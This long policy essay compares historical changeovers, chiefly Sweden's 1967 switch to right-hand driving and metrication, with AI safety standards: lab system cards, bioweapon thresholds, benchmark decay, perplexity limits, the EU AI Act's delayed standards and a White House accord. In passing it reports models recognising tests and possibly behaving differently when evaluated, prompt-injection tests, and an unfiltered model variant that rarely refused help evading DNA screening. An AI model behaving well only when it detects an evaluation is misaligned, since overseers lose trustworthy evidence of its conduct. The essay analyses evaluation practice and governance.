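The switch to driving on the right can hardly account for all of the fall in Swedish road deaths in 1967, because Swedes drove on the left for the first eight months of that year. If deaths are spread evenly over the year, they would have had to drop by more than half in the last four months to produce the annual figure. Baldwin did find fatal accidents "much below the average rate" for the season in the first two months after the switch, but deaths also fell by 11 per cent that year in Finland, where drivers did not change sides.

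By 1970 Swedish deaths were back at their 1966 level, while the neighbours' had risen by 10 per cent. Sweden's deaths had already been growing about two percentage points a year more slowly than its neighbours' between 1960 and 1966. Four more years of that trend would explain most of the gap, so the gap is weak evidence that the changeover had a lasting benefit.

The economist Felix Rösel is more positive. He told Popular Science that an earlier switch could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966, over a quarter of all Swedish road deaths in those years. An effect that large should have brought annual deaths below 1,000 after 1967, unless growing traffic or riskier driving cancelled it out. Popular Science suggests that drivers felt safer and took more chances. We can't tell from the totals whether Rösel is right, but we can tell that the predicted surge in deaths did not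 happen.

### Public support in advance

About two months after the change, 57 per cent of Swedes were in favour of it and 20 per cent were against. Australia's Metric Conversion Board had the same experience and concluded that the general public's "support for the change can only be expected after it". Most people judge a disruption differently once they have been through it. The 50p coin, for example, also became more popular as people used it.

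Sweden therefore shows that a government can finish a changeover most voters have rejected. It doesn't show when voters changed their minds, because nearly twelve years of growing traffic and a long publicity campaign came between the referendum and the switch. It also doesn't show that governments can ignore opposition altogether. In both Sweden and Australia, politicians broadly agreed on the changeover, and theirs may be the support that matters. British ministers did not have that agreement when they withdrew their metric orders in 1978.

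The polls also leave out the countries that gave up, because drivers there never experienced the change. Popular Science notes that proposals to change driving sides in Russia, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan met widespread protests, and many cars there still have the steering wheel on the wrong side. Samoa also faced protests but went ahead in 2009.

### How far these cases can be trusted

The table has only eleven rows, and four of them concern metric units. With eight conditions to choose from, a shorter or different list might fit the results just as well. Some of the marks are also matters of judgement, and anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended. For example, a generous reader could call Britain's decision on metric shops firm until May 1978.

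The list probably also includes too many well-known successes. People remember Decimal Day and Sweden's switch partly because each happened on a single morning and went well. Fewer people remember that Nigeria missed its 1977 target for going metric, even though it banned imports of new non-metric equipment.

The conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to credit any one of them. A government that has firmly decided on a change is more likely to set a date, fund a board and pass a law. Cause and effect may even be reversed, if ministers impose cut-offs mainly on changes they already expect to succeed. The Australian shops are the best evidence against this, because Australia compelled them to change after an earlier attempt had failed.

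Finally, finishing on time does not prove that a changeover was worth its cost. Sweden's changeover cost about 5 per cent of what the country spent on motor transport in a year, and the road deaths alone do not show that it was worth the money. Many organisations met the year 2000 deadline by checking equipment that had no fault. Japan never settled on a single electricity frequency, but it may have been right to keep both and buy converters.

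## Whether there is an AI safety standard ready to adopt

As of December 2026, AI has a settled standard for company procedures but not for models. A frontier developer can earn a certificate for the way it manages AI risks, and it can consult drafts and proposals on how to run evaluations and report them. But developers have not agreed on which evaluations a model must undergo, or on which results make it too dangerous to release. By contrast, British shopkeepers knew by 1967 that the new pound would contain 100 pence, and ARPANET sites learned in 1980 which protocol they would have to run in 1983.

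### From test result to release

Developers test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as ignoring limits its users have set. They publish the results in a system card, a long report released with the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its testing process in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It tests several snapshots of a model during training. For some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score whatever its abilities. The company combines automated tests with red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model, and with trials that measure how much the model improves people's performance. Staff then judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework, the Responsible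 Scaling Policy. Crossing one calls for safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model.

Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted how often the model's actions were flagged. Astra received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor. OpenAI also made a set of these tests a condition of using Astra-based models inside the company.

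The last step in either case is a judgement, even where the framework contains a number. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress. It decided the same about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected because an outside assessment had just put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as three. When an estimate is that uncertain and that close to the threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI has sometimes set that burden in favour of caution. Before Astra's release, it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework.

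### Biological weapons in three safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The wording below comes from the Mythos 5.1 card, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
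| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people |
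| Google DeepMind | Critical | Give attackers with low to medium resources help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower levels look alike, but OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic names no baseline year. Google's "critical" level concerns attackers with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of a later update, explains that Google has since added "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches the critical level. The categories also differ. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers an older model, puts biological weapons under the same heading as chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, while the other two companies group them only with chemical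 weapons.

Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and has not found that any of them reaches CB-2. OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2, its November release, as High (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The tests behind these ratings give little support for concluding that the two companies' models are about equally dangerous, or that either company's are more dangerous.

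Anthropic sets a mark for each automated test, above which it considers the result notable. Mythos 5.1 did as follows:

| Test | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All criteria for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it |
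| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

The first three tests relate to CB-1 and the last two to CB-2. Mythos 5.1 therefore passed the thresholds on both automated CB-2 tests, but Anthropic decided that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic calls those tests early indicators, "necessary but insufficient", and relied more on reports from people who had worked with the model. They found that it seldom produced new ideas, gave optimistic plans until challenged, and made mistakes that only specialists would catch. These reasons are sensible, but another company could hardly apply them in the same way. Even Anthropic's own chemists disagreed when they scored the model's help from 0 to 4. Two rated it level with a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0.

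The card for Mythos 5.2 raises the same difficulty. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to solve a biological problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. No team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed the decision, which the passages he quotes do not specify.

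OpenAI's tests mostly differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for its High and Critical levels. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's descriptions of several new exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench grades the accuracy and novelty of new methods in computational biology. In a third test, by an outside firm, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. None of these has a counterpart among Anthropic's automated tests, though EUREKA-Bench addresses the same issue as Anthropic's complaint about new ideas.

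OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests do seem to overlap in one case. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a test of predicting which virus shells will assemble, with nearly the same name as Anthropic's. The two tests may still use different sequences, computing budgets or scoring. Anthropic ran its version under five sets of conditions, with eight attempts at each, and the ranking of two models depended on the conditions.

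Even a small revision to a test can change how models rank. Anthropic recently updated the software for its virology questions so that newer models could take more time to think. Claude Opus 5 had beaten Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. That is surely right, and by the same reasoning a gap of 0.04 between two companies' models doesn't mean much either.

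Models can be compared fairly when one tester gives them the same test under the same conditions. A developer can do this with its own successive models, although OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its graders and data change. Comparing models from different companies requires an outside tester. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped to build Anthropic's virology questions and also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it had access for 18 days before delivering its final report. It found that an early variant of the model, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every time. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the result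 depended on which configuration SecureBio tested.

### What the existing documents settle

ISO/IEC 42001, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in December 2023, is the closest thing to an official standard. It sets requirements for how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for the risks, how the company assesses them, and how it checks and improves its own procedures. Accredited auditors can certify a company against it, so it is a fully settled standard. But it applies equally to a bank that uses a chatbot and to a frontier developer, and it contains no test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Two certified companies could set quite different limits on their models.

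Governments have worked on how to run evaluations. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national measurement institute NIST, issued a draft for comment, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing a test, running it and reporting the result, but does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. An international network of government AI institutes has also run joint testing exercises. In the third, in July 2025, several institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and focused on testing methods rather than on ranking models. This work is slow, but changeovers need it because laboratories cannot enforce a limit on a model if they get different results when they test it.

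STREAM, a proposal by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), lists what a system card should report about each chemical or biological evaluation, including how the test relates to a threat, how the developer got the model to do its best, and how people performed on the same task. Anthropic gives this kind of detail about its RNA test. It reports that the 57 people had two to three hours, that each model had two hours of computing and eight attempts, and that Dyno Therapeutics, the company behind the test, graded both in the same way. Adopting STREAM would let readers see why two companies' scores are not comparable, though it would not make them comparable.

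Auditing is the least developed of the four. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand attempts by the company to deceive the auditor. Current outside evaluations are more modest. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, but a financial auditor who let clients edit the opinion would risk losing its licence.

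| Subject | Document | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023; companies can be certified | Tests and limits for models |
| Evaluation practice | NIST draft | Issued for comment in January 2026 | Which tests to run and what counts as failing |
| Evaluation practice | Joint testing by institutes | Third exercise held in July 2025 | Any common pass mark |
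| Reporting | STREAM | Researchers' proposal from 2025 | Whether the reported tests are good ones |
| Auditing | Four assurance levels | Researchers' proposal from 2026 | The rules an auditor should check against |

The last gap may soon matter because six companies have told the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in December. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework but, without a common standard, has no agreed basis for judging the framework too weak.

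### Why tests wear out

Unlike the kilogram, an AI test loses value with use. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI helped to vet in 2024, was for a time the standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Memorization could therefore raise a model's score, and faulty tests could lower it.

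Other tests become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had reached the top of the scale. On a related test, Astra scored 99.99 per cent, which leaves almost no room to detect improvement.

A test can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to retire the test of whether a model can evade DNA screening because its automatic grader may reject some designs that would work and pass others that would not. Mythos 5.1's poor score on the test is therefore weak evidence that the model can't evade screening.

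Keeping test material secret slows the first of these problems. Dyno's sequences are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised them. But outsiders then need the owner's cooperation to check or repeat the test. Measuring in yards or metres never required a choice between secrecy and outside checking.

Tests of behaviour are also less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently in deployment. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions, although in that case engineers had programmed the deception. OpenAI's card for Astra says that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh it alongside signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk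 Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A fixed public test of behaviour would probably be affected most, because descriptions of it would end up in the text that later models learn from.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has suggested a measure that avoids some of these problems. On 30 November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

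A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity on a text is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)^(−1/*N*), where *p*₁ to *p*<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

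This measurement is attractive for a standard because it is inexpensive, needs no panel of experts, and would let a regulator set a numerical limit years ahead. The result also improves gradually as models get better, whereas models can reach the maximum score on a test with a fixed number of questions.

The number still needs a careful definition, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a 12-character passage a total probability of 1 in 4,096. If one splits it into three tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 16 and 8, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character removes the difference, since both models score one bit per character. Choosing the text is harder. The record that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) used the company's own code, which other companies cannot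 use to test their models. Any company could use a public text, but models could also be trained on it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep building more capable models without breaking the rule.

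Kaplan works for a competitor that would be subject to the limit, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Developers might still use perplexity as one of several warning signs when deciding whether to run more expensive tests. A standard based on perplexity alone would be precise, but it would measure something other than danger.

### Fixing a standard early or waiting

People who want to wait can point to every worn-out test above. If a 2025 law had required a pass mark on SWE-bench Verified, companies would still be paying to run a test that OpenAI no longer trusts. A law that treated any model as dangerous once it beat the experts' average on the virology questions would cover all of Anthropic's recent large models, because they all score more than twice that average. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls its account a snapshot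 of current practices because the science is advancing so rapidly. A poor standard would also acquire an installed base, as the pound and the yard did in Britain.

Installed bases are also an argument for starting now. Each developer already has its own levels, private tests and record of past results, and each release adds to them. A company that has tracked its models on one set of tests for three years will resist a common set that breaks the series. The result could be a stalemate like the one over fast modems. Waiting also lets companies revise their thresholds as their models approach them. Google's framework has had at least four versions since May 2024, and Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may well be improvements, but each company writes its own thresholds and benefits from loosening them.

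There is good reason to wait before standardising particular tests and pass marks, but little reason to delay reporting requirements. A requirement to state how many attempts a model had, which safeguards were switched off and how people did on the same task will not become obsolete when the next model arrives. It would also provide the evidence for choosing common tests later. European bodies face the same choice in the harmonised standards they are writing.

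### Versions and processes

A standard can also carry a version number and an expiry date. The American Petroleum Institute gives each new set of requirements for petrol engine oil a new grade and eventually declares the old grades obsolete. For AI, a standards body could make the duty to test for biological weapons permanent and replace the list of tests every year, announcing each new list some months ahead so that developers could prepare.

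Developers would need to run both lists on the same models for a period. Unlike a sixpence, which was always worth 2½p, an old score has no fixed equivalent on the new list. When the virology questions were updated, one model's score fell by 0.04 and another's rose by 0.03. A standards body would have to set each new pass mark afresh, with a margin wider than differences of that size.

The other approach is to standardize the process and let the developer choose the tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as a model for a hypothetical company, has headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, suitable tests and rigorous methods. An auditor could check all of these without an agreed pass mark. A process rule could also address Mowshowitz's complaint by requiring a company to write down, before it tests a model, which results would count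 as crossing a threshold.

A known weakness of process rules is that a company can employ a qualified team, give it plenty of time and still choose a test that its model is sure to pass. An AI auditor with a checklist could also check the wrong things thoroughly, as some Year 2000 auditors did. Lasting rules for how to test and report therefore work better combined with a short common list of tests, which outsiders run on every developer's models and replace before the results stop being informative. Developers could start on the rules in 2027, but the common tests need an organisation with secret test material, access to unreleased models and the authority to retire a test that companies have learned to pass.

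## The European Union's AI standards and their deadlines

The European Union set legal deadlines for AI before it had the standards to support them. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and gave companies two or three years to meet duties written in general terms, while a committee worked out the technical detail. The committee ran late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties. Separate duties for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude began on time, with a voluntary code in place of a standard.

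### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a larger group of "high-risk" uses. Annex III of the Act lists some of these, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. In others, AI is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

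Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require a company that sells a high-risk system to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. Article 17 adds a quality management system. The Act does not specify how accurate a recruitment tool must be or what its logs should contain. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, as it does for many other products. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, to write them. It then checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

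After that, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If a regulator questions how two recruitment tools handle risk, the company that followed the standard can produce its records and leave the regulator to find a fault, while a rival that used its own method must first prove that the method satisfies the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but not following it is riskier and usually more work.

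Applying a standard can also spare a company an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products. For a product containing high-risk AI, they can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute rules called common specifications, that cover all the technical requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer has to pay an outside body to assess the product.

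### Why the standards were late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which missed the deadline. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission revised its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

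The order of events explains part of the delay. The request went out fourteen months before the EU published the final Act, so the committee started work while politicians were still negotiating the law. The revised request, which matched the final text, arrived about two months before its own deadline.

The committee also wrote some standards of its own instead of adopting international ones. For the quality management duty in Article 17, JTC 21 wrote what Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, called a "home-grown" European standard, although ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that companies can already be certified against, seemed an obvious candidate. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies.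 This gave the Europeans more control over the content but left them more to write.

Agreement was also slow. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, the committee asked national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus and to support newly appointed experts. Presumably some comments had fallen short and some experts were struggling. Internet standards also took longer when more commercial interests took part, and this committee has to write rules about bias and human oversight as well as engineering.

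In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up work on the standards. Normally, national members comment on a draft, the committee revises it, and the members hold a formal vote. Under the new procedure, a draft that did well at the comment stage could skip the vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately. A company could therefore be building to a standard that the committee was already revising.

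Faster drafting also leaves outsiders less opportunity to object. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in May 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, responded to the complaint by asking the Commission to make the process more transparent. The complaint matters because a presumption of conformity gives legal force to a text that no elected body wrote.

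### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, companies would have six or twelve months to comply with the high-risk duties once the Commission confirmed that standards or adequate substitutes were available, with a final deadline in case the standards never came.

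Parliament and the member governments dropped that link. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law they adopted, sets fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready:

| Duties | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
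| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | No change | No change |

The final text kept only the latest dates in the proposal. Under the proposal, finishing the standards early would have brought the duties forward, so companies could not have known when to be ready. Companies with staff on the drafting committee would also have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but the duties could start before the standards are ready. The preamble says the Commission should have standards or other help in place "in due time", partly to avoid further delays, but the dates apply even if it does not.

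Parliament approved the change in June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law is dated 8 July, although Parliament's timeline gives 29 May. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The duties for high-risk uses would have begun six days later.

The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for older systems. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore avoid requirements that would apply if it first went on sale a month later. By contrast, the ARPANET's managers and the Australian states stopped new hosts and new scales from adding to the installed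 base before the cut-off. The EU's exemption rewards companies for adding to it, and the postponement gave them sixteen more months to do so. The exemption matters less for AI than it would for weighing scales, because developers revise software often, but they now have a reason to avoid any change that a regulator might call significant.

### One standard finished and the rest in draft

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

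Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the main drafts as of July. The Parliament's researchers found in October that all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
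| Quality of data | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| How to assess conformity | prEN 18285 | Draft |
| General-purpose models | None | The Commission had not requested one by October 2026 |

The data sheet counts eighteen published documents from JTC 21, but that total overstates the committee's progress because it includes background reports and a standard for the competence of professional AI ethicists.

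CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that their first standard "changes everything". The standard gives companies a recognised way to organise their governance, documentation and control of a system over its lifetime. But it supports Article 17, not the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so a company can follow it perfectly and still not know how much bias in a recruitment tool is too much.

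Companies could again have very little time to build to the remaining standards once they are settled, because the first high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 was about to go out for national comments in late October 2025 and reached the Official Journal almost a year later. At that pace, a draft that goes out for comments in mid-December 2026 would gain legal effect at about the time those duties begin. To give companies the six months that the Commission first proposed, it would have had to go out by about June 2026. Some drafts may be further along, and the committee may work faster now that it has finished one.

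### A code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. All of them must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

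These developers have a Code of Practice instead of a standard. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, test the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and add safeguards if needed. By the time it releases the model, it also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

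The Code therefore makes a developer's own safety framework part of its compliance with EU law. But it lets each developer choose most of its tests and set its own thresholds, so signing it does not make two developers' limits comparable.

Parts of the Code also need interpretation. Its eighth safety commitment requires a developer to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is effective. Fifteen months after the Code came out, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on what this commitment means, with a checklist.

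By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several smaller companies had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

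Signing the Code gives developers less protection than following a harmonised standard. They can rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties, but it carries no presumption of conformity, as the preamble to the Omnibus confirms. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the law, so Meta has to show that it complies in some other way, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. This makes the Code less vulnerable to free riders than a purely voluntary pledge, provided the AI Office checks non-signatories as carefully as signatories.

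### What the AI Office can enforce

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

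The Omnibus gave the Office further powers over products such as chatbots when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. The Office can inspect premises in the EU, seal records and appoint outside auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the maximum would be €5 million a day. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model generally remains under national regulators.

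Until the high-risk duties begin, the Office can use these product powers mainly to enforce the bans and the transparency rules. It needs enough skilled staff to challenge a frontier developer's own tests. The Omnibus promises it "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

### Whether the EU was right to move the date

Companies had good reason to object to the August 2026 date. They were worried about the lack of standards and technical guidelines, according to another law firm's briefing, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks welcomed the delay. The EU's preamble attributes the change to late standards and late national regulators. A bank that had prepared carefully could still have guessed wrong about what the standards would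 require and had to redo the work. Congress moved its television date for a similar reason, after failing to deliver the coupons it had promised.

The opposite worry is that companies will now expect another delay. Suppose that preparing before a standard is final costs a company an extra €100,000, and that being unprepared at the deadline costs it €400,000. It should prepare early if it thinks the deadline has more than a one in four chance of holding. A company that was 90 per cent sure the August 2026 deadline would hold would have prepared, and so spent €100,000 more than a rival that waited. If that experience leaves it only 20 per cent sure that the December 2027 deadline will hold, it will wait this time.

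No survey yet shows whether companies have reacted this way. Some may also hope for more than a delay. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes to an overly demanding law, and that the EU had only gained time. Companies that agree have a reason to keep lobbying and to put off spending money on complying with the existing rules.

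On balance, the EU was right to postpone the high-risk duties, because no harmonised standard had legal effect in August 2026. But it handled the postponement badly by leaving companies unsure of the date for eight months and by increasing the advantage of selling a system before the rules apply. A second postponement would be harder to defend, since the Commission can write common specifications if JTC 21 is late again. These might be cruder than the committee's standards, but they would give the same presumption of conformity. If the Commission announced by early 2027 which drafts it will replace and when, companies would have something to build to and a reason to believe that the December deadline will hold.

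## The White House accord and American state laws

American developers face a different mix of pledges and laws from the one in Europe. The federal government has a pledge with dates but no penalties. California and New York have laws with penalties, but neither law requires an outside audit.

### Four commitments and six companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed. The text filled one page, with the signatures on another. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

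- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards, and said it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time (Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

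Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed. Meta signed the accord but had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which Microsoft and Amazon both signed. The Code is backed by a law and fines, so a company's signature on one document is a poor guide to what it will accept in another.

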